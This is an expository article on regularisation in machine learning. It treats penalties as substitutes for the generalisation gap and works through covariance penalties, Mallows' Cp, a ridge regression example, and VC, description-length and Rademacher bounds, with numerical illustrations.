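# Regularisation as control of the generalisation gap

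## What is the generalisation gap, and why add it to the training loss?

In machine learning, regularisation is the practice of steering training towards some models and away from others that fit the training data equally well. The most common way is to add a penalty to the training loss, such as the sum of the squared parameters, which discourages large parameters. Textbooks give several reasons for adding a penalty. One is based on the generalisation gap, which is a model's average loss on new data minus its average loss on the training data. The loss on new data is therefore the training loss plus the gap. Minimising the training loss alone ignores the gap, so the penalty is added as a substitute for it.

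Guedj's lecture slides *On generalisation and learning* (2026) write the expected loss as the training loss plus the generalisation gap. The expected loss is therefore at most the training loss plus a bound on the gap. Guedj proposes minimising this second sum, so that the bound serves as "an original training objective" as well as a safety check.

### Two averages and an identity

A supervised learner starts from a training sample S of n examples, z₁ to zₙ. Each example pairs an input, such as a photograph, with a label, such as "cat". A model with parameters w turns inputs into predictions, and a loss function ℓ(w, z) measures how bad the model's prediction is on example z. In classification, the simplest loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. For numerical predictions, the usual choice is the squared error. The standard theory assumes that the training examples are drawn independently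 from a distribution D, and that the new examples the model will be used on also come from D.

Two averages of the loss matter. The expected risk is the average over the whole distribution, and the empirical risk is the average over the n examples in hand:

R(w) = E[ℓ(w, z)], with z drawn from D

R̂(w) = (1/n) [ℓ(w, z₁) + … + ℓ(w, zₙ)]

Subtracting the empirical risk from the expected risk and adding it back gives

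R(w) = R̂(w) + [R(w) − R̂(w)].

The bracketed term is the generalisation gap. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls this equation a "tautological, yet important identity". It holds for any w, trained or untrained, and any sample, even if the examples are not independent.

Definitions of the gap differ slightly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses an absolute value, which discards the sign. The sign is worth keeping because, as the lecture note *Machine Learning* (2025) points out, an expected risk below the empirical risk is not a problem, so an upper bound is the useful one. Other writers define the gap as test error minus training error. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) objects that test error only estimates the expected risk, and that treating the two as the same can hide noise in the test set, reuse of the test data and shifts in the distribution.

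The identity puts everything the learner does not know into a single term, but it does not provide a training method. The bracket contains R(w), and *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) notes that nobody can calculate R(w) directly because D is unknown. Minimising the whole sum would not help, because the two copies of R̂(w) cancel and leave R(w), which the learner already could not minimise.

### Why the gap is usually positive

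The generalisation gap is zero on average for a model fixed before seeing the data, so there is little reason to add it to the training loss of such a model. Rosasco's *Learning bounds for ERM* gives the calculation. Each training example is a draw from D, so the average of ℓ(w, zᵢ) over possible samples is R(w), and the mean of n such terms has the same average. The gap can still differ from zero on a particular sample. For a loss between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality (which limits how far an average of independent bounded values can differ from its expected value) puts the gap below √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) with probability at least 1 − δ. With 100 examples and δ = 0.05, that bound is about 0.12.

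The calculation does not hold for a trained model ŵ, because ŵ depends on the same examples used to score it. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) treats learning as selection because the average training loss and the average expected loss may differ once we use the sample to choose the model.

On average over samples, the model with the lowest empirical risk has an expected risk at least as high as its training loss. Let ŵ be that model, and let w* be the model with the lowest expected risk. On every sample, R̂(ŵ) is no higher than R̂(w*), so the average of R̂(ŵ) is no higher than R(w*). Since R(ŵ) is never lower than R(w*), the average gap R(ŵ) − R̂(ŵ) cannot be negative, although the gap on a particular sample can be. The same argument holds if training adds a penalty that does not depend on the data, because the penalty on ŵ appears on both sides and cancels.

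Suppose the labels are coin flips, and 1,000 classifiers guess them, each by flipping its own coin. No classifier can beat chance on new data, so each has an expected risk of exactly 0.5. On n = 100 training examples, the number of mistakes a classifier makes has mean 50 and standard deviation 5, and roughly one classifier in 1,100 makes 34 or fewer. The best of the 1,000 will therefore have a training error near 0.34 and a gap of about 0.16. This is larger than 0.12, the bound that Hoeffding's inequality gives at 95% confidence for a single classifier chosen in advance. The larger gap doesn't contradict the inequality, because the bound doesn't cover a classifier chosen for its training score.

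The size of the effect depends on the number of guessers and the number of examples used to score them. The best guesser's training error is about 0.42 with 10 guessers and about 0.26 with a million. With the original 1,000 guessers scored on 10,000 examples, the gap falls to about 0.016.

The coin-flip contest involves no training in the ordinary sense, and neither does a similar example in the lecture notes *Generalization*, in which someone keeps whichever of 100 randomly initialised neural networks fits best. Real training searches a vastly larger set of candidates and also finds real structure, so a low training loss is due partly to that structure and partly to luck. Memorisation is the extreme case. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* considers a predictor that has memorised the labels of the students it has seen, at most half of the student body, and can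 do no better than guess about the rest. Its training loss is zero and its expected loss is at least ½ × ½ = ¼, so its gap is at least ¼.

A fresh test set gives an unbiased estimate of R(ŵ), and subtracting the training loss gives an unbiased estimate of the gap. But if people use test scores to decide which model to keep, those scores become optimistic for the same reason that training scores are. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* notes that popular test sets are often used for tens of thousands of evaluations. *Inventing a coin-flip classifier* (2023) points out that the top entry in a public competition combines skill with luck, and that the two can't be separated from the leaderboard alone.

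### From the gap to a penalty

The generalisation gap is usually positive, and its differences between models affect which one has the lowest expected risk. For example, suppose hypothetical model A has training loss 0.10 and gap 0.15, while model B has training loss 0.14 and gap 0.03. A has the lower training loss, but B has the lower expected risk, 0.17 compared with 0.25. A learner that cannot observe the gaps needs a computable substitute, P(w). This can be an estimate of the gap, intended to be right on average, or an upper bound, intended to be too low with at most a small probability δ.

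How good must a substitute be? Write G(w) for the gap, and let ŵ minimise R̂(w) + P(w). By definition R̂(ŵ) + P(ŵ) is at most R̂(w) + P(w) for every other w. Replacing each R̂ by R − G and rearranging gives

R(ŵ) ≤ R(w) + [P(w) − G(w)] − [P(ŵ) − G(ŵ)].

If the substitute equals the gap everywhere, both brackets vanish, and if it is off by the same amount for every model, the brackets cancel. In either case ŵ is the best model available. Only errors that vary between models can mislead the learner. Suppose a bound gives 0.30 for A and 0.18 for B, which is too high by 0.15 in both cases. The sums are 0.40 and 0.32, and the learner correctly picks B. Now suppose a different bound gives 0.16 for A and 0.20 for B. This bound is nearly exact for A and only slightly looser than the first for B, but the sums are 0.26 and 0.34, so the learner wrongly picks A. A tighter bound can therefore rank models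 worse than one that is too loose to be a useful guarantee.

This inequality adapts one from Arlot and Massart (2008), in *Data-driven Calibration of Penalties for Least-Squares Regression*, who study how to choose among several fitted models, one from each of a family of model classes. They call a fitted model's gap the "ideal penalty", since adding it to the training loss would give the true prediction error. Because the ideal penalty depends on the unknown distribution, they recommend a penalty as close to it as possible. *Model selection by resampling penalization* (2009) estimates the ideal penalty by resampling the data. An older method uses the gap's average value over possible samples. *Minimal penalties and the slope heuristics* (2019), a survey, explains that theory can justify this method only if the actual gaps stay close to their averages for all the candidates at once, which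 rules out collections of candidates that are too large. Each of the thousand coin-flippers, for example, has an average gap of zero, so a penalty built from those averages would be zero for all of them and would not correct the winner's gap of 0.16.

What practitioners finally minimise is usually neither the gap nor a faithful substitute for it. It has the form

R̂(w) + λΩ(w),

where Ω(w) is some measure of the model's size or complexity and λ is a number that somebody tunes. The penalty λΩ(w) may borrow its shape from a bound or an estimate, but its scale comes from elsewhere. It is worth keeping the three objects apart:

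| Object | What it is | Can the learner compute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | R(w) − R̂(w) | No, because it contains R(w) |
| Substitute | An estimate of the gap, or an upper bound on it | Yes, under stated assumptions |
| Penalty | λΩ(w), with λ tuned | Yes, but its value need not be close to the gap |

Theory can guide the choice of λ, though it often can't give a value. Rosasco derives a bound of the form A/(λ√n) + λB on how far a regularised model falls short of the best in its class, where A collects constants of the problem and B is the size of the best model. Reducing λ increases the first term but decreases the second. Balancing the two makes λ proportional to n^(−1/4), but the right multiple depends on B, which is unknown, so Rosasco suggests choosing λ with held-out data instead. In the slides, Rosasco adds that the error often does not blow up in practice as λ shrinks, and that the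 bound predicts it would because the bound is rough.

Arlot and Massart estimate the scale of the penalty from the training data. They write the penalty as a constant K times a known shape, such as the number of parameters, and track which model is selected as K grows. While K is too small, the selected model is one of the largest candidates. At some value of K, the selected model's size drops sharply, and they set K to twice that value. They prove that this works for least-squares regression with piecewise-constant functions, and conjecture that it holds more widely.

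Tuning λ on held-out data takes computation, and it also weakens the case for treating the penalty as a stand-in for the gap. Tuning estimates expected risk directly, so a penalty can do well whether or not it resembles the gap. Some definitions obscure this. *Mean-field methods and algorithmic perspectives for high-dimensional machine learning* (Aubin, 2020) defines regularisation as any modification to the learning problem made to reduce the gap. This defines regularisation by its purpose, so whether a given penalty actually reduces the gap has to be tested by experiment.

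### Two other ways to split the error

Fit plus gap is easy to confuse with two better-known decompositions. One of them splits the excess risk, which is how much worse the trained model ŵ is than the best conceivable predictor. Let R* be the lowest expected risk that any function could achieve, and w* the best model in the class that the learner searches. *Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation* (Brown and Ali, 2024) writes the excess risk R(ŵ) − R* as the sum of the approximation error, R(w*) − R*, which comes from searching a restricted class, and the estimation error, R(ŵ) − R(w*), which comes from having only n examples. Neither term includes the training loss. *Generalization* shows that the estimation error equals the gap of ŵ, plus R̂(ŵ) − R̂(w*), plus R̂(w*) − R(w*). When ŵ minimises the training loss, the middle term is never positive, and the last averages zero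 because w* does not depend on the sample. The average estimation error is therefore at most the average gap, and it can be much smaller. In the coin-flip contest, every classifier is as good as any predictor could be, so both errors are zero, while the winner's gap is 0.16.

Bias and variance come from averaging over training sets. Suppose we train on many samples of size n and record the prediction at each input. For squared loss, the expected risk averaged over those samples is the sum of three terms: noise, which no model can remove; bias, the squared distance between the average prediction and the best possible one; and variance, the spread of the predictions around their average. (Many books call this bias term the squared bias.) The training loss does not appear in this sum either. Writers often equate bias with approximation error and variance with estimation error, as *Statistical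 Learning Theory* (2008) does. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) calls the pairs similar in quality but not the same. Brown and Ali prove that approximation error is only one component of bias, and that estimation error contributes to both bias and variance. The pairs do coincide for ordinary least squares, which may be why writers equate them. They differ when the average of several models lies outside the class, as the average of two one-step functions generally has two steps. In an experiment with regression trees, Brown and Ali found that bias fell to zero beyond depth 6 but approximation error did not, so even the best tree of that depth was still worse than the best possible predictor.

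## When can the gap be computed exactly?

The gap of one trained model depends on the unknown distribution, but the average gap over possible training sets sometimes has a formula the learner can evaluate. The classic case is regression with fixed inputs. Suppose a chemist measures a reaction rate at n chosen temperatures and wants to predict a second round of measurements at the same temperatures. Only the noise in the labels differs between the two rounds.

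Suppose each label is yᵢ = f(xᵢ) + εᵢ, where f is the unknown true function and the noise terms εᵢ are independent, with mean zero and variance σ². Training on these labels produces a fitted value ŷᵢ at each input. Let yᵢ* be a new label at xᵢ, drawn independently from the same distribution as yᵢ. Under squared-error loss, the training error is the average of (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² over the n inputs. The risk here is the expected value of the same average with yᵢ* in place of yᵢ.

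### The covariance formula

Efron (1986), in *How Biased Is the Apparent Error Rate of a Prediction Rule?*, calls the gap the "optimism" of the training error and proves a formula for its average. For squared error the proof is short. Expand the difference between the new and old errors at one input:

(yᵢ* − ŷᵢ)² − (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² = yᵢ*² − yᵢ² − 2yᵢ*ŷᵢ + 2yᵢŷᵢ.

Now average over the old and the new noise. The squared labels have the same average, so they cancel. The fresh label is independent of the fitted value, so yᵢ*ŷᵢ averages E[yᵢ]E[ŷᵢ]. That leaves 2(E[yᵢŷᵢ] − E[yᵢ]E[ŷᵢ]), which is twice the covariance between the label and its own fitted value. Averaging over the n inputs gives

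E[gap] = (2/n) [Cov(y₁, ŷ₁) + … + Cov(yₙ, ŷₙ)].

The proof does not depend on how the fitting works. The covariance measures how closely the fit follows the noise. If noise raises a label and the fitted value tends to rise with it, the training error at that input falls, but a fresh label there will not contain the same noise. The average gap is zero for a procedure that ignores the labels and 2σ² for one that reproduces every label, because the covariance is then σ² at every input.

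For many methods the fitted values are weighted sums of the labels, ŷ = Sy, where the matrix S depends only on the inputs. The covariance at input i is then σ²Sᵢᵢ, and the formula becomes

E[gap] = 2σ²·df/n, with df = S₁₁ + … + Sₙₙ.

The quantity df is the effective number of parameters, or effective degrees of freedom. For ordinary least squares on p linearly independent variables, S projects the labels onto a p-dimensional space, so its diagonal entries sum to p.

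*Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* (Patil, Du and Tibshirani, 2024) uses the general definition of df, the sum of the covariances divided by σ², for fits that are not linear in the labels. The learner then has to find the covariances from a single data set. If the noise is Gaussian and the fitted values vary smoothly enough with the labels, df equals the expected sum of the derivatives ∂ŷᵢ/∂yᵢ, by a formula due to Charles Stein, and the learner can often compute these derivatives. *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression* (Rosset and Tibshirani, 2017) reports that for the lasso, which penalises the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, df is the expected number of non-zero coefficients.

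### Mallows' Cp and Akaike's criterion

Adding the average gap to the training error gives an unbiased estimate of the risk. For least squares with p variables, the estimate is

Cp = training error + 2σ²p/n.

*Some Comments on Cp* (Mallows, 1973) uses a rescaled version, which ranks models in the same order, to compare regressions on different subsets of the available variables. Each extra variable adds a penalty of 2σ²/n, so it is worth including only if it reduces the training error by more than that. In practice σ² is also unknown and is usually estimated from the residuals of the largest model.

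Mallows did not recommend simply choosing the subset with the lowest Cp. When the variables are uncorrelated, that rule keeps a variable if its estimated coefficient is more than √2 (about 1.4) standard errors from zero. It keeps a variable whose true coefficient is zero about 16% of the time. Mallows calculated that in the worst case, when every true coefficient is about 1.9 standard errors from zero, the selected model's expected squared distance from the true function is 65% larger than the full model's.

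Akaike's information criterion applies the same idea to models that output probabilities. The loss is −2 times the log-likelihood. Efron shows that for logistic regression the average gap in this loss is approximately 2p/n per example, or 2p over the whole training set, which is the term Akaike's criterion adds. If the noise is Gaussian with known variance σ², −2 times the log-likelihood equals n/σ² times the training error, plus a constant, so Akaike's criterion and Cp rank models identically.

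Efron's theorem also covers the count of wrong predictions. In one example, a logistic regression with two parameters used distance to predict whether a professional footballer's field-goal kicks would succeed. It was wrong on 31 of the 100 kicks used to fit it, and the estimated average gap was 0.012. When it was refitted to 20 of those kicks chosen at random, it was wrong on 8 of the 20, and the estimated gap rose to 0.066.

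These corrections are known as covariance penalties. *Resampling Plans and the Estimation of Prediction Error* (2021) counts them among the main ways to estimate prediction error, along with cross-validation and the bootstrap, which refit the model on parts or resamplings of the data.

### A ridge regression example

Ridge regression minimises R̂(w) + λ‖w‖², where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared coefficients. Suppose there are n = 100 examples and d = 20 input variables, and the variables are orthonormal, meaning uncorrelated and scaled so that XᵀX/n is the identity matrix. The true function is linear with coefficients w*, where ‖w*‖² = 1, and the noise variance is 1.

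With orthonormal inputs, ridge regression divides every least-squares coefficient by 1 + λ. The effective number of parameters is therefore 20/(1 + λ), and the average gap is 0.4/(1 + λ). The risk is the sum of three terms:

- the noise, 1
- the bias, [λ/(1 + λ)]², because shrinking removes that fraction of the true coefficients
- the variance, 0.2/(1 + λ)², which is the least-squares variance σ²d/n after shrinking

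Subtracting the gap from the risk gives the average training error.

| λ | df | Training error | Gap | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.800 | 0.400 | 1.200 |
| 0.2 | 16.7 | 0.833 | 0.333 | 1.167 |
| 0.5 | 13.3 | 0.933 | 0.267 | 1.200 |
| 1 | 10 | 1.100 | 0.200 | 1.300 |
| without limit | 0 | 2.000 | 0 | 2.000 |

Regularisation helps here because, as λ increases from zero, the gap at first falls faster than the training error rises. The risk is lowest at λ = σ²d/(n‖w*‖²) = 0.2, where the gap is only a sixth smaller than with no penalty. At λ = 0.5 the gap is a third smaller, but the training error has risen by as much as the gap has fallen, so the risk is back at its unpenalised value of 1.20. Minimising the gap alone would mean increasing λ without limit, which shrinks every prediction to zero.

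The learner cannot use the formula for the best λ directly, because it contains the unknown w*, but can compute the training error plus 0.4/(1 + λ) for every λ. For each fixed λ, this sum equals the risk on average. Mallows extended Cp to ridge regression in this way. In the example, the λ that minimises the sum multiplies the least-squares coefficients by 1 − 0.2/A, where A is their squared length. If A is below 0.2, the best choice is to shrink them to zero. When A takes its average value of 1.2, the factor is 5/6, so λ = 0.2. Mallows pointed out that this is a form of Stein's shrinkage estimator, and that with four or more coefficients it beats least squares on average, whatever the true coefficients are.

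Choosing λ this way introduces a small new bias. The sum is correct on average for each fixed λ, but its lowest value is too low on average, for the same reason that the best coin-flipper's training error was too low. Tibshirani and Rosset (2016), in *Excess Optimism*, prove that for this kind of shrinkage the shortfall is equivalent to at most 2 effective parameters, or 0.04 in the example. The shortfall can be much larger when searching over subsets. They cite a rough calculation by Breiman for choosing among all subsets of p uncorrelated variables, none of which has any effect. With p = 20 and n = 100, the lowest Cp would be too low by about 0.17. *A comment and erratum on "Excess Optimism"* (2021) corrects an error in the 2016 paper but finds that its main conclusions about choosing subsets still hold. The general remedy is for df to count any tuning that used the labels, as *Understanding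 Randomization in Greedy Model Search* (2025) notes. The covariance formula still applies to the whole procedure, including the tuning, but df is then harder to calculate.

### The average gap belongs to a procedure

Each value of λ defines a different fitting procedure, and the covariance formula gives the average gap of each one. The formula does not give a penalty P(w) to add to the training loss of each weight vector, because the average gap of any fixed weight vector is zero.

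On a particular data set from the ridge example, the gap of a fixed w is

R(w) − R̂(w) = c + 2u·(w − w*),

where c is σ² minus the average of the squared noise terms, and u = Xᵀε/n records how the noise happens to correlate with each input variable. The gap is linear in w. It is large for weights that lean in the direction of u and small for weights that lean the other way. The ridge penalty, by contrast, grows equally in every direction. Least squares lands exactly on w* + u, where the gap is c + 2‖u‖², and this averages 0.4, as the table says it should. A learner who knew u could subtract the noise's contribution and recover w* itself, but u is exactly what the learner cannot see.

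In this example, choosing λ to make the penalty as large as the gap works poorly. The average value of λ‖ŵ‖² equals the average gap at λ = 0.5, where ridge regression does no better than least squares. At the best λ, the penalty averages 0.167, half the average gap.

Even for a single fitted model, the average gap can be a poor guide to the actual one. Efron simulated 100 data sets of 20 examples each and fitted a logistic regression to each. The true error rate averaged 0.342 and the training error 0.254, so the average gap was 0.088. The formula estimated this average well, with a standard deviation less than a quarter of cross-validation's. But across the data sets, its estimates had a correlation of −0.84 with the actual gaps, so they tended to be lowest where the actual gap was highest. Adding the estimate to the training error still helped overall. The training error was below the true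 error in 80% of the data sets, and the corrected figure was below it in 54%.

### Old inputs and new inputs

All the formulas so far concern new labels at old inputs. Most uses of machine learning involve new inputs as well, and the gap can then be much larger. For least squares with Gaussian inputs and a truly linear function, Rosset and Tibshirani give the exact average:

E[gap] = (σ²p/n) [2 + (p + 1)/(n − p − 1)].

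With n = 100, p = 20 and σ² = 1, the expected gap is 0.453 at new inputs, compared with 0.40 at the old ones. With p = 50 it is 1.52 compared with 1.00, and with p = 90 it is 10.9 compared with 1.8. Cp is therefore a reasonable guide only when examples greatly outnumber parameters.

If the true function is not linear, bias also contributes to the gap, and a formula based on p and σ² cannot account for it. In simulations with non-linear functions, the mean squared error of the corrected Cp reached ten times that of leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each example from a model trained on the others. Cross-validation has the advantage because it tests the model on new inputs.

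For least squares, new inputs are never easier on average than old ones, but this is not true of every method. Rosset and Tibshirani prove that under a heavy enough ridge penalty, predictions vary less at new inputs than at old ones. In their simulation with 300 examples, 100 variables and labels of pure noise, the variance at new inputs fell to about three quarters of the variance at old ones as λ grew.

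Curth (2024), in *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well*, argues that this change of setting also undermines the textbook view that a more complex model has lower bias and higher variance. Curth tests this view on k-nearest-neighbour regression, which predicts the average label of the k closest training examples and is most complex at k = 1. At a training input, the closest example is the input itself, so k = 1 has no bias, and raising k lowers the variance but increases the bias, as the textbooks say. At a new input, even the closest example has a different input, so averaging several neighbours on different sides can reduce the bias as well as reducing the variance from σ² to σ²/k.

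In Curth's simulation, with 100 training examples, five input variables and a non-linear function, both bias and variance at new inputs fell as k increased from 1 to 10, so there was no trade-off in that range. Even with no noise in the labels, an intermediate k predicted new inputs best, although k = 1 made no errors at the training inputs. This is one simulated function, but it shows that the textbook rule can fail for a simple method with few variables.

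The two settings differ most for models that fit their training labels perfectly. At the old inputs, every such model has the same fitted values, the same df of n and the same risk of 2σ². Curth points out that double descent therefore cannot occur there. Double descent is a pattern in which risk rises as the number of parameters approaches the number of examples, then falls again as more are added. In a linear regression with 100 examples, Curth found that this second fall occurred at new inputs, while the risk at the old inputs stayed flat. The fixed-input formula gives the exact risk of these models at the old inputs, but it cannot help choose between them when the inputs will be new.

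Patil and colleagues adapt df to new inputs by defining it as the number of variables with which a reference least-squares fit would have the same gap there. In an illustration with 100 examples and up to 300 variables, the old df stays at 100 once the model can fit every label, while one version of the new df falls as more variables are added. Their method describes how complex a model is, but it doesn't make the gap easier to compute, because calculating the new df requires an estimate of the prediction error.

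Training inputs sometimes recur at test time. Curth gives the example of records that reduce a continuous characteristic to two categories, so that people who differ in that characteristic can share the same recorded input. Fitting the noise in such data does harm, so the classical warnings against overfitting apply.

Even at old inputs, an exact value is harder to get for a neural network, because its fitted values are not a fixed weighted sum of the labels. In *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry*, Kharel, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2026) instead give an upper bound on the average gap of ridge-penalised models, including neural networks. The bound depends on the training error and on an effective dimension, similar to df, calculated at the trained model. It also requires conditions on the noise and on how the trained model responds to changes in the labels.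 They note that their analysis does not extend directly to new inputs. For the ridge example at λ = 0.2, with Gaussian noise, the bound is about 1.9, while the exact average gap is 0.33.

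## How does a bound over a whole class of models become a penalty?

The exact formulas for the average gap apply only in special settings, such as fixed inputs and known noise. In other settings, the learner can use an upper bound on the gap that holds for every model in a class, and therefore for whichever model training selects. Such a bound requires only independent examples from D and a loss with a limited range, here 0 to 1. In its simplest form, however, the bound is the same number for every model in the class, so it does not affect which one training selects.

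### Bounding every gap at once

Write h for a model and H for the class that the learner searches. For one model fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality says that the gap exceeds ε with probability at most exp(−2nε²). The probability that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their probabilities, a fact known as the union bound. So if H contains |H| models,

Pr[some h in H has R(h) − R̂(h) > ε] ≤ |H| exp(−2nε²).

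Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

R(h) − R̂(h) ≤ √[(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/(2n)].

The trained model is a member of H, so the bound covers it however the learner chose it. For the 1,000 coin-flip classifiers with n = 100 and δ = 0.05, the bound on the gap is 0.223, and it has to hold on 95% of samples. The winner's gap is typically about 0.16 but exceeds 0.19 on about 4% of samples, so the bound is only slightly higher than it needs to be.

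The union bound is nearly tight here because the guessers are independent. It is looser when the models resemble each other, because a sample that makes one model look better than it is does the same for similar models, and the sum counts that sample many times. The bound depends on the size of the class only through its logarithm. With a million guessers it rises to 0.290.

Most classes used in practice are infinite, and one rough remedy is to count only the models that a computer can store. A model with d parameters of 64 bits each has at most 2^(64d) settings, so ln|H| is at most about 44d. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) call this the discretisation trick in *Understanding Machine Learning*, and note that the resulting bound depends on how the machine represents numbers.

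A better method for classifiers with two labels is to count the labellings they can produce. On n inputs there are 2ⁿ possible labellings. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension V of a class is the size of the largest set of inputs for which the class can produce every labelling. Consider classifiers that label a number 1 if it lies below some threshold and 0 otherwise. They can give a single input either label, but they cannot label the smaller of two inputs 0 and the larger 1, so V = 1. For rectangles with sides parallel to the axes, V = 4. The VC dimension often equals the number of parameters, but a class built from sine waves with adjustable frequency has one parameter and an infinite VC dimension.

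Once n exceeds V + 1, the number of labellings is at most (en/V)^V, which grows much more slowly than 2ⁿ. This number can take the place of |H|. In the version that Bartlett, Boucheron and Lugosi (2002) use in *Model Selection and Error Estimation*, every h in the class satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(h) − R̂(h) ≤ √[(V ln(2en/V) + ln(4/δ))/n].

The 2n inside the logarithm appears because the proof compares the training sample with an imaginary second sample of the same size, so only the models' labellings of those 2n inputs matter.

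### Why the bound must vary between models

Adding 0.223 to the training error of every coin-flipper leaves their order unchanged. In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) make the general point that the bound is constant within a fixed class, so minimising training error plus the bound is the same as minimising training error alone.

A constant bound is still useful as a guarantee. If every gap in the class is between −ε and ε, the model with the lowest training error has an expected risk within 2ε of the best in the class. The bound can also help in choosing how large a class to search. But it becomes a penalty only if it varies between models, and there are two standard ways to make it vary.

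Vapnik and Chervonenkis set out the first, structural risk minimisation, in a 1974 book. The learner fixes a sequence of nested classes H₁ ⊂ H₂ ⊂ H₃ …, such as polynomials of degree 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each class has its own bound, εₖ(δₖ), which holds with probability at least 1 − δₖ. The learner splits the total failure probability δ between the classes, for instance with δₖ = 6δ/(π²k²), so that the shares sum to δ. By the union bound, all the bounds then hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. Let k(h) be the first class that contains h. The objective is

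R̂(h) + εₖ₍ₕ₎(δₖ₍ₕ₎).

In practice the learner finds the model with the lowest training error in each class and then compares the sums. Suppose there are three classes, 10,000 examples and a total δ of 0.05, split equally. With some made-up training errors, the VC bound gives:

| VC dimension | Lowest training error | Bound on the gap | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.040 | 0.340 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.096 | 0.216 |
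| 100 | 0.05 | 0.252 | 0.302 |

Minimising the training error alone would select a model from the largest class, but minimising the sum selects one from the middle class. Splitting δ between the classes raises the middle bound only slightly, from 0.095 with a single class to 0.096. The amount added by searching many classes grows only with the logarithm of the class's position in the sequence.

### Giving each model its own weight

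The second way to make the bound vary is to divide δ between individual models. Before seeing the data, the learner gives each model h a prior weight P(h), with weights that sum to at most 1. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to h with failure probability δP(h), and adding up the failures, shows that with probability at least 1 − δ every h satisfies

R(h) − R̂(h) ≤ √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/(2n)].

The right-hand side is a penalty that is larger for models with less weight. Equal weights of 1/|H| give back the constant bound for a finite class, but the class can now also be countably infinite. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, stresses that the weights need not describe how the data arose. If they are poorly chosen, the bound still holds but is looser. PAC-Bayes theory extends the same idea to penalties on distributions over models.

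File sizes are a convenient source of weights. Suppose each model has a description in bits, and no description is the beginning of another. If someone flips a coin until the flips spell out a complete description, a description of b bits comes up with probability 2^(−b). These probabilities sum to at most 1, so P(h) = 2^(−b) is a valid weight, and ln(1/P(h)) = b ln 2. For a model stored in 8,000 bits, with n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, the penalty is

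√[(8,000 × 0.693 + 3.0)/100,000] ≈ 0.236.

Ordinary files do not satisfy the condition that no file is the beginning of another. Wilson corrects for this by adding 2 ln b to the numerator, which raises the penalty here by less than 0.001.

This penalty discourages memorisation. At 8,000 bits, each further bit adds about 0.000015 to it. Suppose a learner adds an exception to the model to fit one mislabelled training example. Just singling out one input among 50,000 takes about 16 bits, which adds about 0.00024 to the penalty. Correcting one error lowers the training error by 0.00002, less than a tenth of that increase. A rule that takes 16 bits is worth adding if it corrects a dozen errors.

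The penalty reaches 1, making the bound vacuous, when the model takes about 144,000 bits (18 kilobytes) to store. To get a useful bound, any large neural network would need either severe compression or far more training data.

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David caution against reading the description-length bound as a proof that simple models generalise better. The same model might have a description of 100,000 bits in one language and 3 bits in another, and the bound is valid in both as long as the learner chose the language before seeing the data. A short description is informative because few models can have one. At most 2^b models can have a weight of 2^(−b) or more, so the penalty on h reflects the size of the class of models with at least as much weight as h. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that classical theory justifies a preference for simple classes in this way, and that calling an individual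 model simple provides no such justification.

### Measuring the penalty from the data

VC bounds hold for every distribution D, so they have to allow for the worst one. They are hard to improve by that standard, because structural risk minimisation with VC penalties comes within a constant and a logarithmic factor of the best possible worst-case performance. But Koltchinskii, in *Rademacher Penalties and Structural Risk Minimization* (2001), argues that the bounds are often much too large for a particular distribution. The VC dimension itself is also often unknown, so learners have to use an upper bound on it within the VC bound.

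Koltchinskii's alternative measures how well a class can fit random noise on the inputs at hand. Let σ₁ to σₙ be random signs, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The Rademacher complexity of the class is

Rad(H) = E[max over h of (1/n)(σ₁ℓ(h, z₁) + … + σₙℓ(h, zₙ))],

where the expectation is over the signs. For any single model the sum averages zero. The maximum is large only if, whatever the signs turn out to be, the class contains a model whose losses are high where the sign is +1 and low where it is −1. If a class of classifiers can produce every pattern of errors, some model is wrong on exactly the examples with sign +1. About half the examples have that sign, so the complexity is ½.

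A second sample from the same distribution links Rademacher complexity to the gap. The expected risk of h is its average loss over draws of the second sample, so the gap is the average difference between its losses on the two samples. Swapping an example with its counterpart in the other sample changes the sign of one term in this difference but not the difference's distribution. The signs can therefore be random, which implies that the largest gap in the class averages at most twice the average Rademacher complexity. For the 1,000 coin-flippers, the complexity is about 0.16, which limits the average largest gap to 0.32, twice its true value. For a class that can fit any labels, as many large neural networks can, the limit is 1 and the bound is vacuous.

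The learner can estimate this complexity without knowing D. Koltchinskii shows that, for classifiers, finding the maximum for one draw of the signs is equivalent to minimising the training error on randomly relabelled data. A suitable class should separate the two labels when they are correct but not when they are random. With penalties of this kind, the selected model's risk is, with high probability, at most the smallest value over the classes of

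lowest risk in the class + 5 × (average size of the largest gap in the class) + a term of order 1/√n.

Here "the largest gap" means the largest in absolute value. Apart from the factor of 5, the learner therefore does nearly as well as it would if it were given the largest gap for each class.

Bartlett and colleagues propose a penalty that requires only one extra round of training. They split the sample into two halves and define the penalty as the largest amount by which any model's error on the first half exceeds its error on the second. To compute it, they flip all the labels in the first half and minimise the training error on the altered sample. If the lowest error is e, the penalty is 1 − 2e. The penalty is therefore 1 if some model in the class fits the altered sample perfectly, and 0 if the best model is wrong on half of it. They also study a version that averages over random splits,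 which takes more computation but has a better guarantee.

Both methods assume that the learner can find the model with the lowest error on the altered labels, which is often infeasible. If the search stops short of that model, it underestimates the class's ability to fit noise, and the penalty is too small. Bartlett and colleagues note that their guarantee still holds if the algorithm in effect searches a smaller class exactly, because the guarantee then needs to cover only that class. Koltchinskii suggests computing the penalty over only the finite set of models that the algorithm builds during training.

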